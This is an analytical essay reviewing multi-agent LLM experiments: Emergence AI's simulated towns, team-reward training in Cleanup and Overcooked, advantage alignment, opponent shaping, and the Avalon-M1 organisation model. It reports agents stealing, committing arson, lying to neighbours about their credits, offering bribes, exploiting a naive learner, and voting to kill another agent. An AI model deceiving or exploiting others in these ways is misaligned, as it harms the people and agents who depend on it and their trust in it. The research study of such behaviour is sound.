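| Grok | 0 | 183 | Low | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | 0 | 0 |

The amount of crime alone doesn't explain why the Grok town died out in about four days while the Gemini town lost no one in 15. The Grok town had 183 crimes and the Gemini town had 683, which is about 46 a day in both. Crime may have hurt Grok's agents more, since there were fewer of them left to commit it each day.

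GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes and were all dead within seven days. According to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They were also inactive in other ways. Only 23.5% of the buildings had visits from at least three agents, compared with 88.2% in the Claude town, and no agent voted on any of the proposals.

Survival is therefore a poor measure of good motives. Of the four single-model towns, one was peaceful and survived, one was violent and survived, one was violent and died out, and one was peaceful and died out. A low crime count is not much better when the agents hardly do anything. Akkil and colleagues label the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", although their definition of that category requires an intact population.

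### How the indicators work

The paper scores each town on eleven indicators, including survival, crime, credit inequality and the amount of public writing. Two of these indicators need careful interpretation.

*Conformity* is the share of votes cast in favour. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and about 325 of them (98%) were in favour. Akkil and colleagues consider 55 to 85% healthy and call anything higher a rubber stamp. The prompt had told agents to weigh the pros and cons and not "simply vote 'for' everything", so the high rate looks like the agreeableness that Park and colleagues noticed in Smallville, again overriding an instruction.

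The voting rule probably exaggerates this conformity, however. A proposal needed the support of seven agents out of ten, and the proposer counted as one of them. In the excerpts the paper prints, a proposal took effect as soon as six others had voted for it. Suppose six agents like a proposal, three dislike it, and the six vote first. If voting then closes, the recorded conformity is 100%, although a third of the eligible voters opposed the proposal. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which fits this pattern.

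The second indicator concerns relationships. An agent could label any other agent with one of 20 types, such as collaborator, rival or best friend. The evenness of these labels is Simpson's index:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of labels of type i, and D is the probability that two labels drawn at random with replacement are of different types. GPT-5-mini's agents declared only one relationship in the whole run, so one type had a share of 1 and D = 1 − 1² = 0. Claude's agents used five types, and D was 0.65. It would have been 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.80 if they had used all five equally often, so some types were much more common than others.

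D also rises with the number of types, since a town that uses only two can't score above 0.5, however evenly its agents use them. The mixed town used twelve types and scored 0.81, the highest of the five. GPT-5-mini's score of zero shows only that its agents formed almost no relationships, because evenness can't be measured with a single type.

### Lies in the town without crime

To look for lies, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions, then checked the suspected lies against the records of credits, votes and actions. Of 28 suspected lies in the mixed town, only 12 were confirmed, and the false alarms included agents' truthful reports of a theft.

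The Claude town had no crime, but it had the most confirmed lies. In the typical case, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the ledger showed it still had some. The count overstates the gap between towns, because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times. The 29 messages flagged in the Claude town came from about six episodes, and 11 of them belonged to declared experiments with false claims.

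It also bears on why there was no crime. Akkil and colleagues write that the rules forbade deception as well as theft and violence, but neither the prompts they print nor the town's founding constitution bans lying. So Claude's agents obeyed the prohibitions listed next to the tools, but some cheated their neighbours where no written rule forbade it. This pattern would result from a learned habit of following written rules, but not from concern for the neighbours.

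The audit also found agents who proposed corrupt deals but often did not appear to follow through. Grok's agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two traded votes and no completed bribes.

### Values, skill or fiction

The five towns got the same prompt, so the large differences between them must come from the models or from chance. The prompt did invite crime, and a study that claimed crime had arisen by itself would fail the Minimal-Control test in *The PIMMUR Principles*. But all the agents read the same invitations, so these can't explain why Claude's agents declined them and Gemini's accepted.

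The prompts differed in one line, which began "Your brain is powered by" and ended with the name of the agent's model. Grok agents were therefore told that they were Grok, and a model's training data may include a good deal of recent web text about how Grok is supposed to behave. Akkil and colleagues did not run the towns without this line, which would have been an easy check.

A town of copies can also turn a small difference between models into a large one. Suppose that every crime provokes r further crimes on average. Each unprovoked crime then leads to 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) crimes in total, which is 2 when r = 0.5 and 10 when r = 0.9. Two models that are equally likely to commit an unprovoked crime could therefore end up with a fivefold difference in total crime because one retaliates more. These values are invented, but the log of the Grok town does begin with retaliation, when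 Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor hit back within the same minute.

Even if we attribute the differences to the models, the experiment can't distinguish between at least three explanations. The most natural is that the models have learned different values, so that Claude gives more weight to not harming a neighbour than Gemini or Grok does.

The models may also differ in skill. To stay alive, an agent had to make something worth showing, get to Victory Arch in time, win votes, and go home to recharge. An agent that couldn't do this had more reason to steal, whatever its values. Akkil and colleagues say they chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models to save money, but Claude Sonnet was in the middle of Anthropic's range. They also used a version of Grok that doesn't reason before it acts. The choice of models may therefore have favoured Claude. The donor game had the same problem.

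Finally, some models may have treated the town as a story. The arson tool came with an instruction to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like advice to an actor. Akkil and colleagues describe the Gemini town as a "shared hallucination", in which agents kept up elaborate narratives that had no basis in the town's records. An agent that is writing a drama may set fire to a library because a fire suits the plot. Framing of this kind also seemed to affect behavior in the Sugarscape experiment, although there the word "game" reduced the violence.

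Further runs could distinguish between these explanations. If giving the agents free energy ended the thefts, scarcity was the main cause. If Gemini's agents stopped burning buildings once the word "character" was removed, much of the violence was role-play. If neither change made a difference, the case for different values would be much stronger.

### Different neighbours

The mixed town shows how the same models behaved alongside other models. The table gives violations as a share of all actions by each model's agents.

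| Model | Among copies of itself | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The Claude figure comes from one agent on one day. Kade, the risk researcher, had no violations in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened her and then stole from her twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, had none.

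Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Kade's case is weak evidence for that, because the model's weights did not change and Kade did not start committing arson or robbing bystanders. A simpler reading is that the model already tended to retaliate, and nobody in the Claude town provoked it. The difference between Kade's records in the two towns could even be luck. At the mixed-town rate, an agent would have about a one-in-four chance of committing no violations in 1,826 actions, the number Kade took in the Claude town, though none of the other nine agents there committed one either.

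Grok's drop is much larger. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of a peaceful majority, although elsewhere they describe the Claude pair as surrounded by a violent majority. Their counts support a peaceful majority, since Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations. If most neighbours don't retaliate, chains of revenge end early, which would lower Grok's rate without any change in its norms.

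But Grok's roles changed along with its neighbours. In the mixed town, Grok ran the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, the two characters whose instructions most encouraged confrontation. In the Grok town, both had been heavily involved in the fighting within 90 minutes. A fair test would compare Grok's three mixed-town characters with the same three in the Grok town, but the paper doesn't give those figures.

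Akkil and colleagues argue that violation rates depend on the model and not the job. They cite Kade, whose rate was 3.6% when Grok ran the character in the Grok town and 0.07% when Claude ran it in the mixed town. But Kade's neighbours also differed between the two towns. Within the mixed town, the three Gemini agents' rates ranged from 0.6% for Anchor to 7.8% for Flora, so one model under one set of rules can behave very differently depending on the job or on what happens to the agent.

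A model's weights stay the same from town to town, but they link situations to actions, so it is misleading to describe a motive as a fixed amount of something, such as aggression. Claude stole in one town but not in another, so "Claude doesn't steal" describes only one of them. "Claude rarely steals, but may steal from someone who keeps burning its home" fits both, though it rests on a single episode. To learn a model's motives, researchers would have to vary its neighbours as deliberately as they vary the prompt.

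The study's most widely reported event also happened in the mixed town. After her relationships and the town's government had broken down, Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal and wrote in her diary that this was the only act left that "preserves coherence". Tech Monitor quotes the company describing this as the first recorded case of an agent choosing to end itself. The vote is a fact, but the diary is weaker evidence of why she cast it, for the same reason that applies to the explanations Smallville's invited guests gave for missing the party.

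Deaths like this one are enough to explain why crime in the mixed town levelled off after rising steeply. According to the company's account, seven of the ten agents had died by then. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint.

Akkil and colleagues also present some of the Claude pair's projects as constructive behaviour that emerged over time. Lovely built a brick monument to the dead and published a statistical study of aggression that cited an earlier paper by Kade. The prompts supplied the motives for this work, although its specific forms, such as the monument, came from the model. Lovely's job description included preserving the town's history, Kade's included publishing every result, and every agent read that science was the "richest calling" in the town.

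### From the town to real deployments

The company ran each town several times and reports that the overall pattern held, but it doesn't give the number of runs and published figures from only one run of each town. Even those figures don't always agree. The paper's breakdown of the mixed town lists 237 violations, while the company's account lists 352 crimes, and the paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one part and 56 in another. The paper also reports that Grok's agents approved proposals at a high rate and that the mixed town was close to gridlock, while the company's account places both in the healthy range. Large contrasts, such as 683 crimes against none, would remain despite errors of this size, but smaller ones might not.

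The press treated the result as a ranking. Angelo's (2026) headline was *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, although Akkil and colleagues expressly decline to rank the models. Newer models have since replaced all four models.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* raises the question of whether agents would do the same in the real world. There are good reasons to doubt it. An agent that handles a firm's invoices doesn't die when its balance runs out, and it would steal by misusing an ordinary payment tool, whereas agents in the town had a command called "steal" with a note that stealing is illegal. Labelling crimes makes violations easy to count, but also easy to avoid for a model that has learned to obey labels. Claude's clean record may therefore be weak evidence of how it acts where the harm is unlabelled, and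 the lies about credits are a reason to worry. Gemini's record may be just as hard to apply to the real world, since a burned building in the town was usable again after four hours.

Emergence AI, which also sells agent systems, concludes from the study that such systems need formally verified safety controls, meaning limits that a mathematical proof shows the program can't break. The study didn't test such controls in any of its five towns, but it shows that written prohibitions alone restrained some models far better than others.

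The company published a second experiment in September 2026, with seven towns and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false rumours. 杨 reports in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* that in one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to kill another agent.

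## Cleanup, Commons Harvest and Overcooked: agents trained on a shared reward

The societies described so far used models that were already trained, so researchers could change what the agents read but not their learned motives. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained the agents inside the games. After each batch of games, they adjusted the agents' weights according to how well the whole team had done. This lets researchers compare the reward with the behaviour it produced.

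### Three games

Cleanup has seven agents, a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples regrow only while the dirt stays below a threshold. Agents score a point for each apple they eat and nothing for cleaning, so a team does well only if some agents clean while others eat.

Commons Harvest tests whether agents can limit how much they harvest. It has seven agents and six patches of apples. An apple regrows only while at least one apple is left on its patch, so a team that picks every apple on a patch loses that patch for good.

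In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, cook them, plate the soup and deliver it. Mao and Perrault used two kitchens with one cook on each side. In Asymmetric Advantages, each side has everything needed to make soup, so working together is optional. In Forced Coordination, one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so the cooks must pass things across a counter.

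Cleanup and Commons Harvest come from research on agents without language models. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes both in a collection of more than 50 simulated worlds. Overcooked, which is based on a video game, also began as a test for agents without language models.

Cleanup is usually a social dilemma because each agent keeps the points for its own apples, and a cleaner gives up points to help the others. Mao and Perrault rewarded every agent with the team's total, so cleaners and eaters received the same reward. Their version therefore mostly tests whether agents can coordinate rather than whether they would make a sacrifice.

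### Training a team on one score

An untrained model could not play these games with basic moves such as "turn left". In Cleanup, one agent faced west while the nearest dirt lay to the north, and it fired its cleaning beam into the sand. Over 5,250 decisions, the model fired the beam 95.8% of the time, did nothing the rest of the time and never turned. Training on these basic moves only raised the share of decisions to fire the beam to 98.4%, because there were no turns to reinforce.

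Mao and Perrault therefore gave each agent a lettered menu of actions, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple" at a particular spot. The model picks a letter, and an ordinary program works out the steps. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the possible actions from each game's source code. A second program then tried them at random and hid an action in situations where it had failed at least five times and never succeeded. The harness also shuffled the letters at every decision, because models tend to pick A.

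All the agents in a team share one small language model, and each agent has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training changes only the adapters, so two agents that start out alike can become different.

The training method is *group-relative*, meaning that it scores each attempt against the average of its batch. In Cleanup, a batch is four games. If the team eats Rₖ apples in game k, the score for that game, called the advantage, is:

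Âₖ = (Rₖ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the batch's average and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the team eats 86, 98, 102 and 114 apples. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so the advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.

Now suppose that in the best game, one agent chose "clean dirt" at a moment when its weights gave that choice a probability of 0.30. Training adjusts the agent's adapter to increase:

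min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · Â)

where ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, and "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range. If the probability rises to 0.33, ρ is 1.1 and the expression equals 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54. At 0.36 it equals 1.68, and a further rise adds nothing, which limits how much one lucky batch can change the agent. A choice from the worst game would become less likely in the same way, with nothing to gain from going below 0.24. A separate penalty discourages the agent from drifting far from the original model.

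All seven agents get the same advantage, whatever each of them did. An agent that stood still throughout the 114-apple game becomes more likely to stand still. Over many batches, useful choices should appear more often in good games than in bad ones, but the method can't directly distinguish agents that helped from agents that didn't.

### What the teams learned

The table shows average results over 20 test games, after one training run with a four-billion-weight Qwen model.

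| Game | Menu, no training | Trained with one shared adapter | Trained with separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (apples) | 0 | 0.1 | 93.3 |
| Overcooked, cooperation optional (soups) | 0.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Commons Harvest (apples) | 76.6 | 90.4 | 95.7 |

Separate adapters mattered most in Cleanup, where agents have to do different jobs. With one shared adapter, training a cleaner also changed the eaters, and the team kept falling back into doing one job at a time. *Avalon-M1* showed that agents with shared weights can still specialise.

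With separate adapters, three Cleanup agents became eaters, three became cleaners that ate nothing, and one helper hardly moved. The adapters stored these roles, which no prompt had assigned. Altera's Minecraft villagers, by contrast, had their current goals repeated in their prompts.

Mao and Perrault checked this split in only one training run, and its numbers are puzzling. They report 57 to 60 apples for each eater, which adds up to more than 170, yet the team averaged 93. The counts may cover more than one game, but the paper doesn't explain them. The main result is better supported, because four small models all learned to play Cleanup over five runs each, averaging between 60 and 106 apples.

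The action menu also contributed to the roles. In an ablation, agents kept their separate adapters but wrote their actions freely instead of picking from the menu. All seven then ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from game to game.

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, one cook spent about 69% of its choices loading onions and also handled the later stages. The other spent about 72% of its choices waiting, and neither ever used the counter to pass anything. When each cook worked alone, the busy one delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so the waiting cook could make soup. It may also have contributed more to the pair than its waiting suggests, since together they delivered 6.8 soups on average, compared with the busy cook's four alone.

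In the kitchen that required hand-offs, deliveries rose from 0 to 7.6. Neither cook delivered anything alone, but no cook could in that layout. The 7.6 deliveries are sufficient evidence of cooperation because each required work on both sides of the kitchen.

In Commons Harvest, untrained teams had destroyed all six patches by about step 200 of 400. Trained teams still had about 2.5 patches at the end, because roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. In the same test, the number of apples rose 28%, from 76.7 to 98.3. Mao and Perrault understate this gain when they call the reward nearly flat, but the reward gives little indication that untrained teams destroyed every patch and trained teams did not.

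### Why reward is a poor measure of cooperation

A team's reward measures how much it produced. The optional kitchen shows that a high reward can come mostly from one agent's work, and Commons Harvest shows that a modest rise in reward can accompany a large change in how a team treats a shared resource. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) paired trained agents with people in Overcooked and similarly found that partners consistently relied little on each other's actions, even in teams with high scores.

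Counting what each agent does is better, but still isn't enough. The cook and the harvesters both wait, but the cook seems idle while the harvesters seem restrained. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check what happens to the team when the waiting agent acts differently or is absent. Calling the cook selfish would also be a mistake, because it had nothing to gain from letting its partner do the work. It may have learned to wait simply because it happened to be waiting in games that went well.

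Waiting does benefit an agent when effort is penalized. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents that didn't use language models in a similar kitchen, where each agent lost 0.2 points for every move it made. In all 30 training runs, one agent learned to avoid moving and rely on its partner's work. The pairs scored well, but when the researchers paired agents from different runs, two free riders sometimes ended up together and got little done.

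To fix this, they trained each agent with a simulated partner that tries to lower its score while staying close to how the real partner behaves. An agent that relies on its partner for everything does badly when that partner slacks off, so it learns to contribute. With this training, free riding disappeared in the kitchen game. When Qu and colleagues applied the method to pairs of language models that debated mathematics problems, the share of problems that both models answered correctly rose by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pair.

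### When each agent is rewarded for its own payoff

A company that trains an agent to negotiate will probably reward it for its own results, not its opponent's. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects cooperation by training small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves labelled only A and B. In the second, players divided hats, books and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each player privately received rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10 points, while the other valued them at 1. The players exchanged messages and then stated how many coins they wanted. If both demanded all ten, they got five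 each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they told the truth and gave all the coins to the player who valued them more, the average was 50.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated to some extent at first, then stopped. In Trust-and-Split, agents revealed their hands honestly but still demanded all the coins.

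To prevent this, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training judges a move by A¹ₜ, which measures how much better agent 1 did from round t onwards than in comparable games. The new method judges it by:

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · S

A²ₜ is the same measure for the other player. S is the sum of agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds weighted more heavily. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

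Suppose that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and that a generous move is bad for agent 1 (A¹ₜ = −0.5) but good for the other player (A²ₜ = 2). If agent 1 has been doing well, with S = 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 1.3, so training reinforces generosity. If S = −2, the total is −2.3, so training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when the game has gone well for it and less generous when it has gone badly. The method's derivation assumes that the other player will move towards whatever earns it the most reward, so this pattern gives that player a reason to cooperate.

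The table gives average points per player and round when copies of the trained agent played each other.

| Game | Both greedy | Trained without the extra term | Full method | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Dividing items | 82.5 | 83.5 | 111.4 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 29.0 | 41.3 | 50 |

The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, rewarding both players for their combined points, much as Mao and Perrault did. Agents trained this way scored 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split, a nearly perfect score. Against greedy agents, they scored 17.5 while their opponents scored 50.6. Agents that have always shared a reward have had no reason to learn to protect themselves, so the Cleanup cleaners might also keep cleaning for unfamiliar agents that only eat. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost to greedy opponents by a much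 smaller margin, 26.2 to 30.0.

These agents had learned something closer to reciprocity than to kindness, with some willingness to take advantage of partners who don't retaliate. Against the unconditional cooperators, they scored 44.9 points while their partners scored 37.1.

Piche and colleagues compared this with a prompted version of the same strategy. They told an untrained model that it was "crucial" to cooperate at first and then copy the other player's last move. The prompt worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where copying a move means repeating a letter. It was less reliable in the other two games, where the model had to work out whether a proposal counted as cooperation.

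The training method is not always reliable. Typically, two of eight runs ended with greedy agents, and with another model, Olmo3 7B, the output became garbled in all three runs.

### Agents that change what others learn

An agent's learned motives can also depend on who it trains with. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) paired an ordinary learner with a "shaper". Both used Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and they played five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updated its weights after every episode to increase its own payoff. The shaper updated only after all five, based on its total payoff, so training favoured early moves that would change the learner's behaviour to the shaper's advantage. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes.

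In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 point each. When an ordinary learner played against a shaper, the learner got 0.10 points per round and the shaper got 3.96. The learner was trained only for its own payoff, yet it kept cooperating with an agent that almost always defected, even though defecting would have earned it 1 point. During training, the shaper had sharply reduced its cooperation, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrawn the rest.

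Shaping can also benefit both players. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 points each if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a similar count of outcomes within each episode, but this did not reproduce the effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain it. They used one small model that answered with a single letter, and shaping may be harder against agents that can reason or talk. Still, the learner in the prisoner's dilemma shows that we can't infer an agent's tendencies from its reward. Knowing only that it was rewarded for its own points, we would have expected it to play selfishly.

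### A motive to clean or a habit

The Cleanup agents raise the same problem in a milder form. An agent may clean because cleaning gets apples for the team, because it favours a clean river, or because training has made "clean dirt" its usual answer to prompts like these. The first two are motives in the sense used here because they concern outcomes, while the third is a habit.

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a test that psychologists use to distinguish goals from habits in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and watches whether it still presses the lever when no food comes out. The rat should stop if it was pressing to get food and continue if it was pressing out of habit.

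Similar changes to Cleanup would separate the three explanations:

| Change to the game | Favours apples for the team | Favours a clean river | Habit of choosing "clean dirt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples grow however dirty the river is | Stops cleaning | Keeps cleaning | Keeps cleaning |
| A new menu entry cleans the whole river at once | Uses it | Uses it | Keeps choosing "clean dirt" |
| All the other agents are cleaners | Starts eating | Keeps cleaning | Keeps cleaning |

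The agent's weights would stay fixed during the test, so its prompt would have to describe the change, and the researchers would have to check that a model this small understands it. The third change is close to a standard test in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which places trained agents among unfamiliar partners.

Mao and Perrault did not try any of these changes in Cleanup. Their closest test was in Overcooked, where the cook that usually waited made soup once its partner was gone. That rules out a simple habit of waiting, though the cook could still have learned separate responses depending on whether its partner was there.

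Evidence from a simpler game suggests that training can easily teach a model a habit when its designers wanted it to learn a goal. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma-2-2b on the prisoner's dilemma and rewarded it for the two players' combined points. They then tested it on four other games with new labels for the moves. The model had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the combined points, since it cooperated almost every time, even in a game where defecting sometimes produced a higher total.

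A second version, which lost points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, hardly ever did this in the new games. This looks like a more general tendency, but cooperation still had the lower-numbered label, now "action3" instead of "action1", so a preference for the lower number could have contributed. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests they had partly learned to respond to the labels themselves.

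The Cleanup agents trained on a single game with a fixed set of actions, so "habit" is the safer description of what the cleaners learned until someone tests them in changed versions of the game. It would also be useful to compare them with what *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) calls a told copy, which is the model before training, with the training history described in its prompt. If an untrained agent that reads "you have been cleaning the river while others eat" behaves just like the trained cleaner in all the changed games, then the prompt can produce the same behavior as training. If only the trained agent keeps cleaning when apples no longer depend on cleaning, the difference must lie in its adapter.

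## Avalon-M1: a model trained to work as an organisation

In *Avalon-M1*, published in November 2026, the company General Reasoning trained a model whose copies all share the same weights, unlike the Cleanup agents, which had a separate adapter for each role. An agent can therefore differ from the others only in the text it has read, much of which another copy of the model writes.

Each task starts with one agent, the CEO, which decides how many specialists to hire, up to eight, and gives each a title such as "Data Engineer", a role description and a set of tools. It can hire and fire throughout the task. The specialists work at the same time on shared files and post to a message board, where each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all. They can also message one another directly, and any agent can look up everything a colleague has read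 or written.

A specialist's role is therefore a prompted motive, but the CEO wrote the description, not a researcher. Training had made the CEO more likely to write some kinds of description than others, and had also changed what a copy of the model does when it reads that it is, for example, a verifier. The instruction to check other agents' work is in the verifier's prompt, but the model learned to create, assign and carry out such jobs in training.

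The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. General Reasoning started from a pre-trained Nvidia model and fine-tuned it on 38,374 examples generated by another model, GLM-5.2. It then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 147 families of tasks, including programming, betting, scientific research and games.

### One reward for every agent

The harness adds up everything the agents earn in a task:

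R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here rₖ is the total earned by agent k. As in Cleanup, training compares this sum with the sums from other attempts at the same task, here in groups of 16. It then applies the resulting advantage to every token that any agent wrote.

Suppose an engineer earns 60 points by submitting a program, while the CEO and a tester earn nothing. If the 16 attempts average 50 points, training makes the engineer's code more likely, along with the tester's bug report and the CEO's decision to hire a tester. It also makes a pointless joke in a channel more likely, because the method doesn't estimate who helped. This makes the training signal noisy, and General Reasoning needed large batches to train on it.

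Training updates the model only on tokens that agents write, not on tokens they read. The CEO therefore learns to write role descriptions, and the specialist learns to act when given one.

A shared reward alone gives agents no reason to work in parallel, since one agent could earn the same points by working longer. General Reasoning therefore stopped each attempt at a deadline and counted only the points earned by then. The limit was two hours at the start of training and just over five at the end. Many tasks give points for partial progress, such as the share of tests a program passes. Under a deadline, hiring helps if the extra agents earn more points than the team loses by spending time on planning and messages.

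Organisations had an incentive to hire besides the deadline, because General Reasoning fined them for each place they left unfilled. The size of these organisations is therefore weak evidence that the model discovered the value of teamwork. The jobs that the CEO created are more informative, because no reward depended directly on a specialist's title.

### Training only the coordinator

Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026, also creates its own teams. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls it the most openly documented industrial case of a trained coordinator, although Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce it.

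An agent called the orchestrator splits a task into parts and creates up to 100 subagents, such as a physics researcher or a fact checker. Moonshot trained the orchestrator and kept the subagents' weights frozen. According to *Avalon-M1*, Moonshot did this because it is unclear which agent deserves credit for a team's result, and because training all the agents together can be unstable.

The announcement by Kimi, the name under which Moonshot publishes, gives the orchestrator's reward as:

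r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating subagents, because orchestrators otherwise tended to do everything themselves, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term scores the result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the last term. General Reasoning does not describe phasing out its penalty for unfilled places in this way.

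Moonshot also measures time in a way that favours real parallel work. At each stage it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 2 + 30 = 32 steps. Adding a fourth subagent with a short job would leave the total at 32, but splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps would reduce it to 17.

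Because Kimi's subagents are frozen, training can change their behaviour only by changing what the orchestrator tells them. Avalon's specialists can also learn how to respond to a role and how to deal with colleagues. Kimi's subagents had less opportunity to deal with colleagues anyway, since direct communication between them was listed as a future feature at launch.

The two systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show what training the specialists adds. A better test would give the same role descriptions, written by a late version of Avalon's CEO, to specialists from the start of training and from late in training. If both groups did equally well, most of the learning would be in how the CEO writes and assigns roles. If the late specialists did better, they would have learned something about filling those roles. General Reasoning did not report such a test.

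### More leads and more reviewers

The organisations changed considerably during training.

| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, as a share of hires in software-building tasks | about 1% | 11% |
| Attempts with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Titles such as verifier or critic, as a share of hires | 13% | 26% |
| Software plans that divide the program among several builders | 71% | 36% |
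| Software plans with one main builder, supported by testing and review | 22% | 49% |

A peer review here means a message that evaluates a colleague's work and gives a verdict. A language model counted these reviews and classified the plans. In a human audit, 95% of the plan classifications were correct.

In software engineering, the share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while checking roles rose by 13.5 and lead roles by 11.5. In tasks requiring long research reports, research roles fell by 10.9 points and checking roles rose by 6.4. In scientific tasks, research roles fell by 14.3 points. In business simulations, risk management roles rose by 5.8 points.

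Unlike typical managers, the leads did much of the work themselves. A lead engineer used tools to produce work twice as often as the other specialists did, and only 6.5% of its tool calls were for coordination, compared with 31% of theirs. The others sent it their results and read its record 15 times as often as they read one another's. General Reasoning compares this to a surgical team, in which one person operates and the rest assist. Agents with the title "lead" behaved differently from the others, unlike agents given job titles in Orogat and colleagues' test. However, the leads also had their own role descriptions, so the title alone may have had little effect.

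Some reviews were clearly useful. In one mathematics task, a prover relied on the claim that however you colour the numbers 1 to 5 with two colours, two different numbers and their sum will share a colour. A critic refuted it by colouring 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The team submitted another member's proof and got full marks. But a review can also introduce an error. In a chemistry task, a reviewer wrongly changed a ring of four carbon atoms to a ring of three, and a colleague had to fix the mistake.

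Longer attempts may explain part of the rise in reviews. As the deadline moved from two to five hours, the average attempt grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours, leaving more time for at least one review. But agents also used more tokens on reviews per hour of activity, up from about 900 to 2,900, which longer attempts can't explain by themselves. Lead roles also rose from about 2% to 8.2% of hires on EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering problems that the model did not train on, so a change in the mix of training tasks can't account for that increase.

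The fine for unfilled places may have contributed too. A CEO that has to hire eight specialists must find eight jobs for them, and a reviewer is less likely than another builder to overwrite a colleague's code. General Reasoning did not train a version without the fine.

The ideas of a lead engineer and a code reviewer almost certainly came from text about human companies, and the harness supplied the CEO role. Models can form a hierarchy even without this kind of training. *Avalon-M1* cites an Anthropic test in which a hundred Claude agents had only messaging tools. About a dozen agents became sub-leads on one set of mathematical tasks, but no hierarchy formed on another task. Training on the collective reward therefore seems to have made an existing pattern more common rather than created it.

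The agents also developed habits that nobody had rewarded directly. Their thumbs-up reactions, mostly used to acknowledge a message, rose from about 0.5 per attempt at the start of training to about 8 by the end. People use the reaction the same way on office message boards, so the agents probably learned its meaning from human text. The reward could have caused the increase, either because acknowledgements help a team or because they happened to appear in successful attempts. This shared use of the thumbs-up is a convention in the sense used here. Unlike the letters in the naming game, it is stored in the weights, so a new organisation starts with it.

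### Helpful colleagues and cautious players

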